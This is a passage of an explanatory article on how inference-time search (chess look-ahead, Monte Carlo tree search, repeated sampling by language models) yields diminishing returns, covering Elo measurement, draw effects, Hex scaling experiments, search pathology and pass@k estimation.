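# Diminishing Returns of Inference-Time Search, and Whether Its Results Improve the Underlying Model

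## What search at inference time is and how its returns are measured

Inference-time search is extra computation that a trained model uses on a single task, either to generate and compare alternatives or to extend and revise one line of reasoning. A chess program searches when it looks several moves ahead instead of playing the move that first looks best. A language model searches when it writes a hundred solutions to one problem and returns one of them, or when it reasons for several pages before it answers. Much of the literature calls this test-time scaling. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model, as distinct from the training compute used to make it.

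Search can make a model much stronger on a task, but each further gain usually requires a multiple of the compute already used, and many methods reach a point where more compute no longer helps. Whether search results can improve the model itself is a separate question from how fast these gains shrink, and it needs different evidence.

### A chess position and an equation

Suppose White has a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8 behind pawns on g7 and h7, a rook on d8 and a queen on b2. It is White's move, and Black is threatening to take the knight. White can win by sacrificing the queen on g8 with check. The king cannot capture the queen because the knight guards that square, so the rook must. The knight then moves to f7 with checkmate, since Black's own rook and pawns occupy every square next to the king. The line takes three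 plies, a ply being one move by one player.

A policy is a model that chooses among the available moves by assigning each a probability. A value function is a learned estimate of the expected outcome from a given position. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) use one neural network for both. It takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move and an expected result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).

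Both the policy and the evaluation can be wrong here. A policy might give the queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, because throwing away a queen is nearly always a mistake. An evaluation that only counts material does worse, because it puts White ten points behind after the rook captures. White then has a knight and three pawns against a queen, a rook and two pawns, and the usual count is nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a knight and one for a pawn. A program that stopped there would reject the winning move. The game ends one ply later, and the rules of chess determine who won. The rules are the verifier, which is the term for whatever judges the candidates a search produces.

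The same parts appear in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a school problem as an example. A fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14 and x = 14. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a solution gives the probability of the whole solution. Some of the probability goes to solutions with mistakes, such as expanding 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7, which leads to x = 7.

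Substitution catches the error, since 7/14 does not equal 2/5 and 14/35 does. Few problems have such a quick and certain check, so researchers often train a model to judge solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, updating the estimate after every token. On a partial solution, this estimate acts as a value function. Lightman and colleagues instead trained a process reward model, which judges each step, on steps that people had labeled positive, negative or neutral. They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, so five steps at 95% each give a score of about 77%.

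A step score and a value estimate can differ. Rewriting 5x = 2(3x − 7) as 10x = 4(3x − 7) is correct and deserves a high step score, but it brings the solution no closer to an answer.

### Looking ahead, sampling, and reasoning for longer

Look-ahead treats the task as a tree in which the nodes are positions and the branches are moves. The program uses the policy to prioritise branches and the value function to score the positions where the search stops. In Monte Carlo tree search, which Silver and colleagues use, the program runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves with few visits, a high probability under the policy and a high average value. The program then chooses its move based on the visit counts at the top of the tree. Language models can search in the same way, with reasoning steps in place of moves, and *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search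 for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes systems in which a process reward model guides the search.

Parallel sampling is simpler. The model writes N answers independently, and a rule determines which one to return. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) lists the usual rules: return the most common answer (majority voting), the answer with the highest verifier score (best-of-N), or the answer with the highest total verifier score across all samples that gave it (weighted voting). The choice of rule can matter more than the number of samples. If 60 of 100 attempts at the fraction problem give 7, only 10 give 14 and the rest scatter, majority voting returns 7, while best-of-N with substitution as the verifier returns 14.

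The remaining form is longer reasoning within one answer. The model keeps writing, and might try its 7 in the original fraction, find that it fails and go back to the expansion. For an agent that uses tools, the equivalent is a longer run. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* raises a web-searching agent's limit from 15 tool calls to as many as 100. Parallel attempts cost more money but add little waiting time, since they can run on separate machines. A longer chain of reasoning also costs more money, and it takes longer because each token depends on the ones before it.

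The terminology is not settled. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) divides scaling into parallel, sequential and hybrid, and classes tree search as hybrid because it both branches and builds on earlier steps. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses "internal scaling" for models that learned through further training to use more compute on an answer. That training changes the weights, which then stay fixed while the model writes.

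### What the scores measure

Board-game research mostly reports Elo ratings, which turn a difference between two players into a prediction of the score between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or about 0.76. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, list 0.76 for leads between 198 and 206 points. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so a 200-point lead gives the same expected score among beginners as among champions. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. Ratings can be compared only among players whose games went into the same calculation.

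Draws make rating differences between strong chess players harder to interpret. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analysed 7.7 million rated games and found that the share of draws rises from 22% when the two players' ratings average 1800 to 40% when they average 2400. Draws pull the expected score towards one half, which shrinks the rating gap between strong players. Silver and colleagues likewise note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale for chess programs, compared with shogi or Go. So when a chess program's rating levels off as its thinking time grows, part of the reason may be that more games end in draws.

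For problems with right answers, researchers report two percentages that are easy to confuse. The pass rate is the probability that one attempt by a model solves a given problem. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model's pass rate on a problem is p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a pass rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

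The user receives only the returned answer, and with sampling, the accuracy of returned answers cannot exceed coverage. In the fraction example, ten of the 100 attempts are correct, so the problem counts towards coverage. It still counts as a failure under majority voting because the system returned 7.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use "diminishing returns" for situations that differ a good deal in how much further improvement they allow. The invented figures below show one system's results on one benchmark as its compute per problem grows.

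| Compute per problem (units) | Accuracy | Gain on previous row (points) | Extra compute per point gained (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | – |
| 10 | 35% | 15 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 50% | 15 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 15 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 73% | 8 | 1,125 |
| 100,000 | 77% | 4 | 22,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 77% | 0 | no gain |
| 10,000,000 | 75% | −2 | no gain |

Up to 1,000 units of compute, the system's accuracy follows the formula 20 + 15 log₁₀(compute), so each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. Returns already diminish in the ordinary economic sense, because each point takes ten times as much compute as a point in the row above, but multiplying the compute still raises accuracy at a predictable rate.

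Between 1,000 and 100,000 units, the gain from each tenfold increase shrinks from 15 points to 8 and then to 4. Each additional point now takes almost twenty times as many units as in the previous row. Beyond 100,000 units, accuracy stops rising and then declines. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar decline with one of their models, whose accuracy rose up to 400 sampled solutions per problem and then fell.

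The performance ceiling depends on the model, the search method and the selection rule together, so changing one of them can raise it. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that sampling with verification kept improving well past the point where majority voting stopped.

Whether returns appear to diminish can also depend on the measure. If successive tenfold increases in compute raise a system's accuracy from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the gain falls from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but the error rate drops by a factor of ten each time. The second improvement matters far more for a task that needs a thousand correct steps in a row.

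### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Published charts of search usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. On such a chart, the first four rows of the table form a straight line that looks like steady improvement. On a linear axis where 1,000 units took up ten centimetres, the 10-unit mark would be one millimetre from the origin, and the last row of the table would be a kilometre away.

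The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote an essay about this effect for the research organisation Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). When the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that cost grows exponentially for steady gains in performance. Readers are more used to logarithmic vertical axes, as in charts of transistor counts, where a straight line means exponential growth in the thing people want. In the invented series, each additional point of accuracy on the straight stretch raises the total cost by about 17% over the previous point.

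Ord calls exponentially rising cost the signature of brute force, though he grants that refined methods sometimes show it too. He compared OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1 with results from plain repeated sampling, and both lines looked roughly straight for scores between about 20% and 80%. The shape of the line therefore does little to distinguish skilful reasoning from repeated attempts. The line can't stay straight because scores can't exceed 100%, and over a wide enough range it bends into an S.

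The axis also makes large differences in cost easy to overlook. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, OpenAI's o3 at its most expensive setting cost roughly $3,000 a task and used over a thousand times as much compute as o1 at its cheapest setting. A few months later, Ord (2025) noted that the published cost estimate for o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200 a task. That tenfold increase moves a point on such a chart by only one gridline. These prices are long out of date.

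Ord prefers a steeper line or a higher plateau to a line shifted left, which only reduces the compute needed for the same results by a constant factor. His example of a steeper line is alpha-beta pruning, a way for game programs to skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. It halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed to look ahead, so each multiplication of the budget adds twice as much depth as it would without pruning. Ord's ranking seems right for judging a method in the long run, but it somewhat undervalues constant-factor savings for someone paying for the compute. A thousandfold reduction would bring the compute needed for the table's 65% down from 1,000 units to 1.

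Logarithmic gains in score may not mean logarithmic gains in value. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a LessWrong post, accepts the argument for everyday use of models but raises the possibility of thresholds. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, the expensive query might be a bargain. The post leaves open whether such thresholds are common. The cost curve alone cannot settle that, because it doesn't measure what a solved problem is worth.

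### What would count as improving the model

Search doesn't change the model. After the chess program finds the queen sacrifice, its policy still gives the move 2%, and the program has to search again if the same position comes up (unless someone stored the answer). The language model that corrected its 7 to 14 is just as likely to make a mistake on the next fraction. Lasting improvement to the model requires changing its weights, for instance by training the policy to prefer the moves or solutions that search selected.

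Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that much depends on whether developers use inference compute mainly to serve users or as part of a larger training programme in the lab. In training, developers run a search once, and every later use of the model may benefit.

Such training should count as improving the model only if the trained model outperforms the base model, meaning the model before that training, on new problems and at the same inference budget. If the problems weren't new, the model could appear to improve by memorising the answers that search had found. The budget must be the same because training often changes how long a model reasons. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord distinguishes training a model in better reasoning techniques from letting it think for longer, and argues that longer thinking accounts for most of the gain in the first step from base models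 to reasoning models. A fair comparison also lets the base model use the budget in whatever way works best for it, including sampling.

Suppose that training on search results raises the accuracy of the system in the table from 20% to 35% on fresh problems at a budget of 1 unit. By this definition the model has improved, and it now reaches with 1 unit an accuracy that used to take 10. If its accuracy at 100,000 units is still 77%, training has reduced the compute needed to get the old results. If accuracy there rises to 85%, the system is also solving problems that it didn't solve before at any budget in the table.

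## How playing strength grows with look-ahead in board games, and why the growth slows

Researchers have tried to relate the strength of chess programs to their computing power since 1978, so board games provide a long record of how much extra search helps. Most of that record comes from programs that compare lines of play with minimax and alpha-beta, as the open-source chess program Stockfish does. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017, uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead. The two methods use compute differently, and errors in the value function affect them differently.

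### Minimax and alpha-beta

Minimax assumes that each player picks their best move. The program generates every sequence of moves down to some depth, applies its value function to the positions at the end and works backwards. Each earlier position gets the highest value among its successors if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. In the chess example above, a three-ply search is enough to give the queen sacrifice the value of a win, because Black's only reply allows mate.

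If each position has b legal moves, a search to a depth of d plies leads to b^d end positions. With 35 legal moves, a typical number for the middle of a chess game, four plies give about 1.5 million end positions and five give about 53 million. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the practical limit of plain minimax is a depth of 8 to 10, even for a program that evaluates millions of positions a second.

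Alpha-beta returns the same move as minimax with less work. Suppose the program has examined White's move A and found that Black's best reply leaves White one pawn ahead. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines leaves White two pawns behind. Black may have an even better reply, but B is already worth at most −2, which is less than A's +1, so the program drops B without examining the other replies. The name comes from two numbers the program carries down the tree. Alpha is the result White can already guarantee, and beta is the result Black can. A position whose value must fall outside that range can't affect the choice of move.

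The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. Had it started with B, it would have examined all of Black's replies to B before finding out that A was better. If the strongest move always comes first, the number of end positions falls from b^d to

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed this best case in 1975. To prove that White can reach a certain value, the program needs only one good move in each of White's positions but must check every reply by Black, so only half of the plies branch. To prove that White can't do better, it needs one good reply by Black to every move by White, so the other half branch. The two proofs share one line of play, which explains the −1. With 35 moves per position and four plies, the count is 2,449 instead of 1.5 million. Each extra ply multiplies the count by √35, or nearly six, on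 average (the increases alternate between factors of about 18 and about 2).

Programs get close to a good move order by searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and trying the best move from the previous round first. Modern programs also take risks that alpha-beta doesn't require. Stockfish drops some unpromising branches, searches others to a reduced depth, and extends lines with checks and other forcing moves. Its FAQ gives version 15.1 an effective branching factor of about 1.5 at high depths. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the same project, has newer counts from a single search of the starting position. Version 17 examined about 631,000 positions to reach depth 20 and 41 million to reach depth 40, an average increase of 23% per ply. To reach depth 49, version 10 needed about 338 times as many positions as version 17.

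Because Stockfish searches selectively, it can miss short checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth, according to its FAQ. *Useful data* also reports what happens when the program has to find its two best moves instead of one, which forces it to search more alternatives properly. This raised its rating by 46 Elo at a fixed depth of 18, but lowered it by 97 Elo with a fixed amount of time. So Stockfish plays worse at a given depth than a more thorough program would, but more than makes up for it by searching deeper. A "ply" in its reports involves much less analysis than a ply did in 1980, so time or the number of positions is now a better unit for comparing amounts of search.

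### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS has no fixed depth. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree built so far until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds this position and runs the neural network on it to get a value and a policy over the next moves. (Older versions instead played the game out with moves chosen at random or by simple rules.) The program then updates the running average of every move on the path with this value, switching the sign at each ply because a good result for one player is bad for the other.

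The PUCT formula decides which move a simulation follows. At each position, the program takes the move a with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) is its probability under the policy, n(a) is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term starts high for a move with a high P(a), shrinks with each visit to that move, and grows slowly while simulations visit other moves.

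The queen sacrifice, with some invented numbers, shows how much the search depends on the policy. Suppose c is 1.5, the policy gives the sacrifice 2% and a quiet move 60%, and an unvisited move has a Q of 0. The quiet move has an average value of 0.1 and takes 80% of the simulations. After 25 simulations, the sacrifice scores 0.15 and the quiet move about 0.31. After 100, a still unvisited sacrifice would score 0.30 and the quiet move 0.21, so the search first tries the sacrifice somewhere between 25 and 100 simulations.

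On that visit, the network returns −0.9 because White is about to be a queen down. The search doesn't visit the sacrifice again until about 4,600 simulations, when it adds Black's forced capture and the network returns −0.95. The third visit comes after nearly 11,000 simulations. If the policy favours the knight move at that point, the simulation ends in checkmate and returns +1. From then on, visits to the sacrifice accumulate quickly.

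If the policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 20% instead of 2%, the third visit would come sooner, after about 130 simulations. The number of simulations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the probability, so a modest improvement in the policy can replace a great deal of search. Plain minimax needs no policy and would find the mate after examining at most 43,000 end positions, but it would spend the same effort on every pointless three-ply line.

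### What one more ply was worth in chess

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had his program Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play against copies of itself that searched one ply less. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews the results. In 100 games at depths of 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply gained an average of 246 Elo. A second experiment, with Joe Condon, used 300 games at depths of 4 to 9 plies and gave 217 Elo per ply. Other groups repeated the test with Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk and found average gains of around 200 to 230, again at no more than 9 plies.

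A constant gain per ply already means diminishing returns to compute, since every extra ply multiplies the compute required. People were surprised that the gain per ply itself didn't shrink, but Heinz thought the experiments were too small to tell. Thompson played only 20 games per match, and a 75% score over 20 games is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true lead anywhere from about 40 to almost 480 Elo.

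Heinz had Fritz 6, a leading commercial program of the time, play 17,150 games against itself. In 2,500 of them, both copies searched 8 plies deep to check that the opening positions were fair, and White scored 51.4%. In the other 14,650, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other.

| Depths (plies) | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Elo gain | Elo gain, draws left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
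| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 243 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 231 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 191 |

The gain per ply fell by half between the second row and the last. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the steps from 9 to 12 plies added less playing strength than the steps from 5 to 7, but couldn't say precisely how much less. Haworth (2003) recalculated the statistics and concluded that the results deserved more confidence than Heinz had given them.

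As depth increased, the deeper program won less often and drew more, but it didn't lose more often. The last column of the table, which excludes draws, shows a smaller decline, from 301 to 191. Draws therefore explain a good part of the slowdown in Fritz's results but probably not all of it, although the figure for the deepest match is based on only 125 losses.

### Draws and the modern record

Later chess programs search many more positions per move, and their gains look much smaller. A LessWrong post from 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested Stockfish 8 while repeatedly doubling its search from about 4,300 to 17.5 million positions per move. The first doubling gained 335 Elo and the last gained 14. The gains in between fluctuate, and the last was measured over 100 games, too few to distinguish 14 Elo from zero, but the downward trend is far too large to be noise.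 The curve also depends on the software. In a comparison in the post's comments, the gain for another program, Houdini 3, fell below 70 Elo per doubling only above 4 million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8's did so at around 1 million.

Draws matter even more for these programs than for Fritz. According to the Stockfish FAQ, top programs of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, especially with longer thinking times. In *time odds matches*, an informal set of tests, doubling the time from one second to two gained Stockfish 14 only 38 Elo, with 84% draws, while the weaker Dragon 2.0 gained 68, with 73% draws. If only wins and losses are counted, the gains are about 290 Elo for Stockfish and 330 for Dragon, which raises Stockfish's gain from just over half of Dragon's to nearly nine tenths. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling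 of uP time?*, one tester similarly reported that gains shrank much less with each doubling when draws were excluded.

The best check comes from *Useful data*, which reports matches the Stockfish developers ran between versions 14 and 17, with version 14 given up to eight times as much time. The Computer Chess Index (2026) dates version 14 to July 2021 and version 17 to September 2024. The developers ran the matches with two sets of openings, one balanced and one that gave one side a clear advantage, which makes draws less common. They played each opening twice, with the colours reversed the second time. The table shows how much version 14's rating rose with each doubling of its time.

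| Version 14's time per game | Version 17's time per game | Elo per doubling, balanced openings | Elo per doubling, unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 49 | 62 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 10 seconds | 26 | 59 |
| 60 to 240 seconds | 60 seconds | 26 | 38 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | 60 seconds | 12 | 42 |

Against the same opponent, Stockfish 14's gain from extra time halves as its time increases when games start from balanced openings, but hardly changes when they start from unbalanced ones. In the last row, 92% of the two-game pairs from balanced openings ended level, so extra search had little room to raise the score. Even with unbalanced openings, the gain drops from about 60 Elo to about 40 when the opponent gets 60 seconds instead of 10. So some of the slowdown is real, but a chart of Stockfish's rating from normal openings greatly exaggerates it.

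The same matches also allow the versions to be compared by playing time instead of Elo. At 10 seconds per game, version 14 needed about six times as much time as version 17 to play equally well. At 60 seconds, it needed about 16 times as much. As the time budgets grew, it became harder to make up for three years of improvements to the program with extra search.

For MCTS in chess, the most recent figures come from an informal report on the TalkChess forum. In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) kept a small network fixed and varied only the number of simulations. The network alone rated 2448 on a private scale. It rated 2734 with 800 simulations per move and 2967 with 12,800. Each of the last four doublings added roughly 55 to 60 Elo, with no sign of flattening. But each rating after the first has a margin of error between 76 and 115 points, so the steady gain per doubling is much less certain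 than the overall rise.

Alsakka also reports that such margins can be badly misleading. One variant of the search seemed to play as well as the original at almost five times the speed. But when the two played thousands of games against each other, the variant was about 200 Elo weaker for the same number of simulations.

### Hex, where no game ends in a draw

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex to study training compute and search together. Hex players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. One player always wins, so draws can't distort the ratings. Changing the size of the board varies the game's difficulty.

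Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and Jones saved copies during training, which gave 2,800 players in all. Each played 1,024 games against the others. Jones set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to zero as a reference point, and the best models matched it. Training took about 500 hours on graphics cards in total. Reaching perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours.

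For each board, Jones took the best rating reached at each level of training compute. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, the ratings start flat at the level of random play, rise in a nearly straight line, and level off at perfect play. On the straight part, ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo. Each step up in board size adds about 500 Elo to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

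All of these results used a search tree of 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the tree from 1 to 512 nodes for a selection of the 9×9 players. Each player's rating followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then leveling off.

A weaker network with a large tree could match a stronger network with a small one. Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much compute at play time. If a network needs a 450-node tree to reach some rating, one with ten times the training compute would need about 30 nodes, and one with a hundred times would need about 2. Beyond that, more training can replace almost no search, because a search needs at least one node. Combined with the 500 Elo gained per tenfold increase in training compute, this trade-off implies a gain of roughly 130 Elo for each doubling of the tree on the steep part of the curve, more than twice Alsakka's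 figure for chess.

Jones had expected play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. He reasoned that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that may arise. His networks were small and the game had a maximum playing strength they could reach, so the exchange rate of 10 to 15 shouldn't be assumed to apply to other systems. Hamrick and colleagues studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, and found that shallow trees did as well as deeper ones in all but their hardest tasks.

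### Why each doubling buys so little

Jones describes a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, in which returns are logarithmic even though there is no ceiling on strength and players make no mistakes. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. The same is true of 2 million numbers against 1 million. The highest number gets harder to beat as a player draws more, so gaining the same advantage again takes another doubling of compute.

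In Elo terms, the model gives 120 points per doubling and 400 per tenfold increase. Jones noticed that his players also won about two thirds of their games with twice the training compute. He suggested that playing Hex might be a matter of having a larger pool of strategies, but added that this could be a coincidence. His slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase implies a slightly higher score for a doubling, about 70%.

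Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, tested Connect Four and Pentago. They expressed playing strength as a power of training compute. The exponent is 1 for the toy model and about 1.3 for Jones's data, but they found 0.55 for both of their games, so a player with twice the compute wins only about 59% of the time. Strength still followed a straight line on a logarithmic axis in all three games, but the rule that twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time did not hold across them.

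Neumann and Gros found the same kind of ceiling as Jones. Their Connect Four ratings rose in a straight line with network size until the players came within ten Elo of a program that plays perfectly, which left larger networks nothing to gain. Chess programs reach a similar ceiling earlier, because a player can hold a draw just by avoiding losing moves, and most positions offer several moves that don't lose.

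An extra ply is useful only if it leads to a different and better move. Gains may therefore also shrink because deeper search changes the chosen move less often, or because the changes matter less. Heinz reviewed several tests of how often the move changes. Monty Newborn ran Belle on 447 positions in 1985, and the rate of changed moves closely tracked Thompson's match results. In a 1997 test of the program Crafty, the rate levelled off, and each new ply between 9 and 14 still changed the best move in about 15% to 17% of positions. Heinz's own program DarkThought stayed at about 15% up to 16 plies. Yet Fritz's gain per ply fell by more than a quarter between 9 and 12 plies, where the other two programs kept changing moves at a steady rate. The programs differ, but the later changes seem to have mattered less, perhaps because the program was increasingly choosing between moves of nearly equal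 value.

### Errors that search selects

A search that picks the move with the highest estimated value favors moves that the value function overrates. If 30 moves are equally good and the value function adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, the move that looks best will be overrated by about two standard deviations on average. With 1,000 moves, the average is 3.2 standard deviations.

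Overrating does no harm when the moves are equally good. But suppose one of the 30 is better than the rest by one standard deviation of the error. The program will choose it only about 18% of the time, because the error in at least one of the other 29 estimates is often high enough to put that move ahead. Picking at random would find the best move 3% of the time, so the value function helps, but it still misses most of the possible gain. Best-of-N sampling with a learned reward model has the same problem.

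In a game tree, minimax also selects for evaluation errors when it chooses the opponent's replies. If Black has 30 equally good replies to each of White's 30 moves, minimax assigns every White move the lowest of 30 noisy values. Even the highest of these minimums is about 1.2 standard deviations too low. The extra ply has replaced an overestimate with an underestimate, and the choice between White's moves now depends on which set of Black replies happens to have the least extreme lowest error.

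Silver and colleagues argued that averaging gives MCTS an advantage over minimax when the value function is a neural network. Minimax passes a single leaf value up to the root, so one large error can decide the move. MCTS averages over many positions, which tends to cancel errors only if they are independent. If a network evaluates an extra rook as winning in a type of position where the defender can hold out forever, it will misjudge nearly every position in that part of the tree, and ten times as many simulations will return the same wrong average.

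Alsakka compared alpha-beta and MCTS using the same value network and reported that alpha-beta levelled off at about 2550 Elo after 6 or 7 plies, whereas MCTS kept improving. He attributes the difference to noise in the network's values. The comparison is weak evidence for this explanation because the levelling off is inferred from two depths, and the rating of the network without search varied between 1661 and 2187 in the alpha-beta tests. Stockfish also plays at the highest level using alpha-beta with a neural network as its value function.

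### When deeper search plays worse

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found that in some mathematical models of games, looking further ahead leads to worse decisions. He called this effect pathology, and Judea Pearl analysed its causes in 1983.

In a simple model of how this happens, each position has two moves until the end of the tree, where each position is independently a win or a loss for the player to move. An earlier position is won if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses. If about 62% of the end positions are wins, about 62% of the positions at every earlier level are wins too. The value function has a 10% chance of misjudging any position, whatever its depth.

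With no search, the program misjudges 10% of positions. It misjudges 11.7% with one ply of search, 14.1% with two plies, and 19.3% with four. The error rate rises because of lost positions. To recognise one, the program has to judge both successors correctly, and if it is right about each 90% of the time, it is right about both only 81% of the time. It does a little better in won positions, where an error about one move may not matter, but not by enough to compensate.

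The model depends on the assumption that neighbouring positions are unrelated. At the opposite extreme, both moves always lead to the same result. If wins and losses are also equally common, two plies of search reduce the error rate from 10% to about 2.8%, and four plies reduce it to 0.3%, because the program is in effect making several independent evaluations of the same result. Chess is closer to this second model, since a player who is a rook ahead is usually still winning after most sensible moves.

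Real games also contain lines that end early, for example in checkmate, where the rules supply the exact value and there is no error to pass up the tree. Pearl considered such early endings an important reason why chess programs escape pathology. Value functions also tend to be more accurate after a series of captures than in the middle of one, so a search that stops partway through can make play worse. In Alsakka's tests, a one-ply alpha-beta search played 34 Elo worse than the network without any search, a difference well within the noise of his measurements. He attributed it to captures whose recaptures lay just beyond the search.

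Over whole games, chess programs show little sign of pathology, where looking further ahead makes decisions worse. In an older test in *Useful data*, Stockfish with 480 seconds per game played 1,000 games against a copy with 60 seconds, winning 561, drawing 434 and losing 5. But pathology can occur in single positions. In 2010, Nau and four colleagues reported finding such positions in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle.

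## Repeated sampling: how often at least one attempt is right

Language models allow a simpler kind of search than searching a game tree. The model answers the same question k times, like the players in Christiano's toy model who draw many random numbers and keep the highest. Coverage, which is how often at least one attempt is right, limits the accuracy of any method for choosing which answer to return.

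### One problem, many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to 1 − e^(−pk), which depends only on the product of p and k. About 0.7/p attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, and about 3/p attempts give 95%.

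*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. Ten attempts would almost certainly include a correct solution to the first problem. The chance would be 84% for the second and 5% for the third. For the third, it would rise to 39% with 100 attempts and 99% with 1,000.

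In practice, nobody knows p. The obvious estimate takes n attempts, counts the c correct ones and puts c/n into the formula, but on average this gives too low a figure. If p is 0.1 and n and k are both 10, the true coverage is 65%, while the estimate averages 49%. Using c/n amounts to drawing k attempts from the n with replacement, which can pick the same wrong answer several times and miss a right one. Chen and colleagues draw without replacement:

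$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n are all wrong. Attempts chosen this way are still independent, so the estimate is right on average. If exactly one of 200 attempts is correct, a random selection of 100 includes it half the time. The estimate for k = 100 is therefore 50%, compared with 39% from the obvious method.

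This estimator works only up to k = n. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that for larger k, the data don't fully determine coverage, however many problems the benchmark has. For example, a model that scores 50% with one attempt per problem might have an even chance on every problem, and its coverage would then approach 100% with more attempts. Or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, and its coverage would stay at 50%.

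### Ten thousand attempts

Research on repeated sampling usually starts from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. They sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem on two sets of maths word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of formal proofs and a set of competitive programming problems. They sampled 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real issues in software projects and the projects' own tests check the result.

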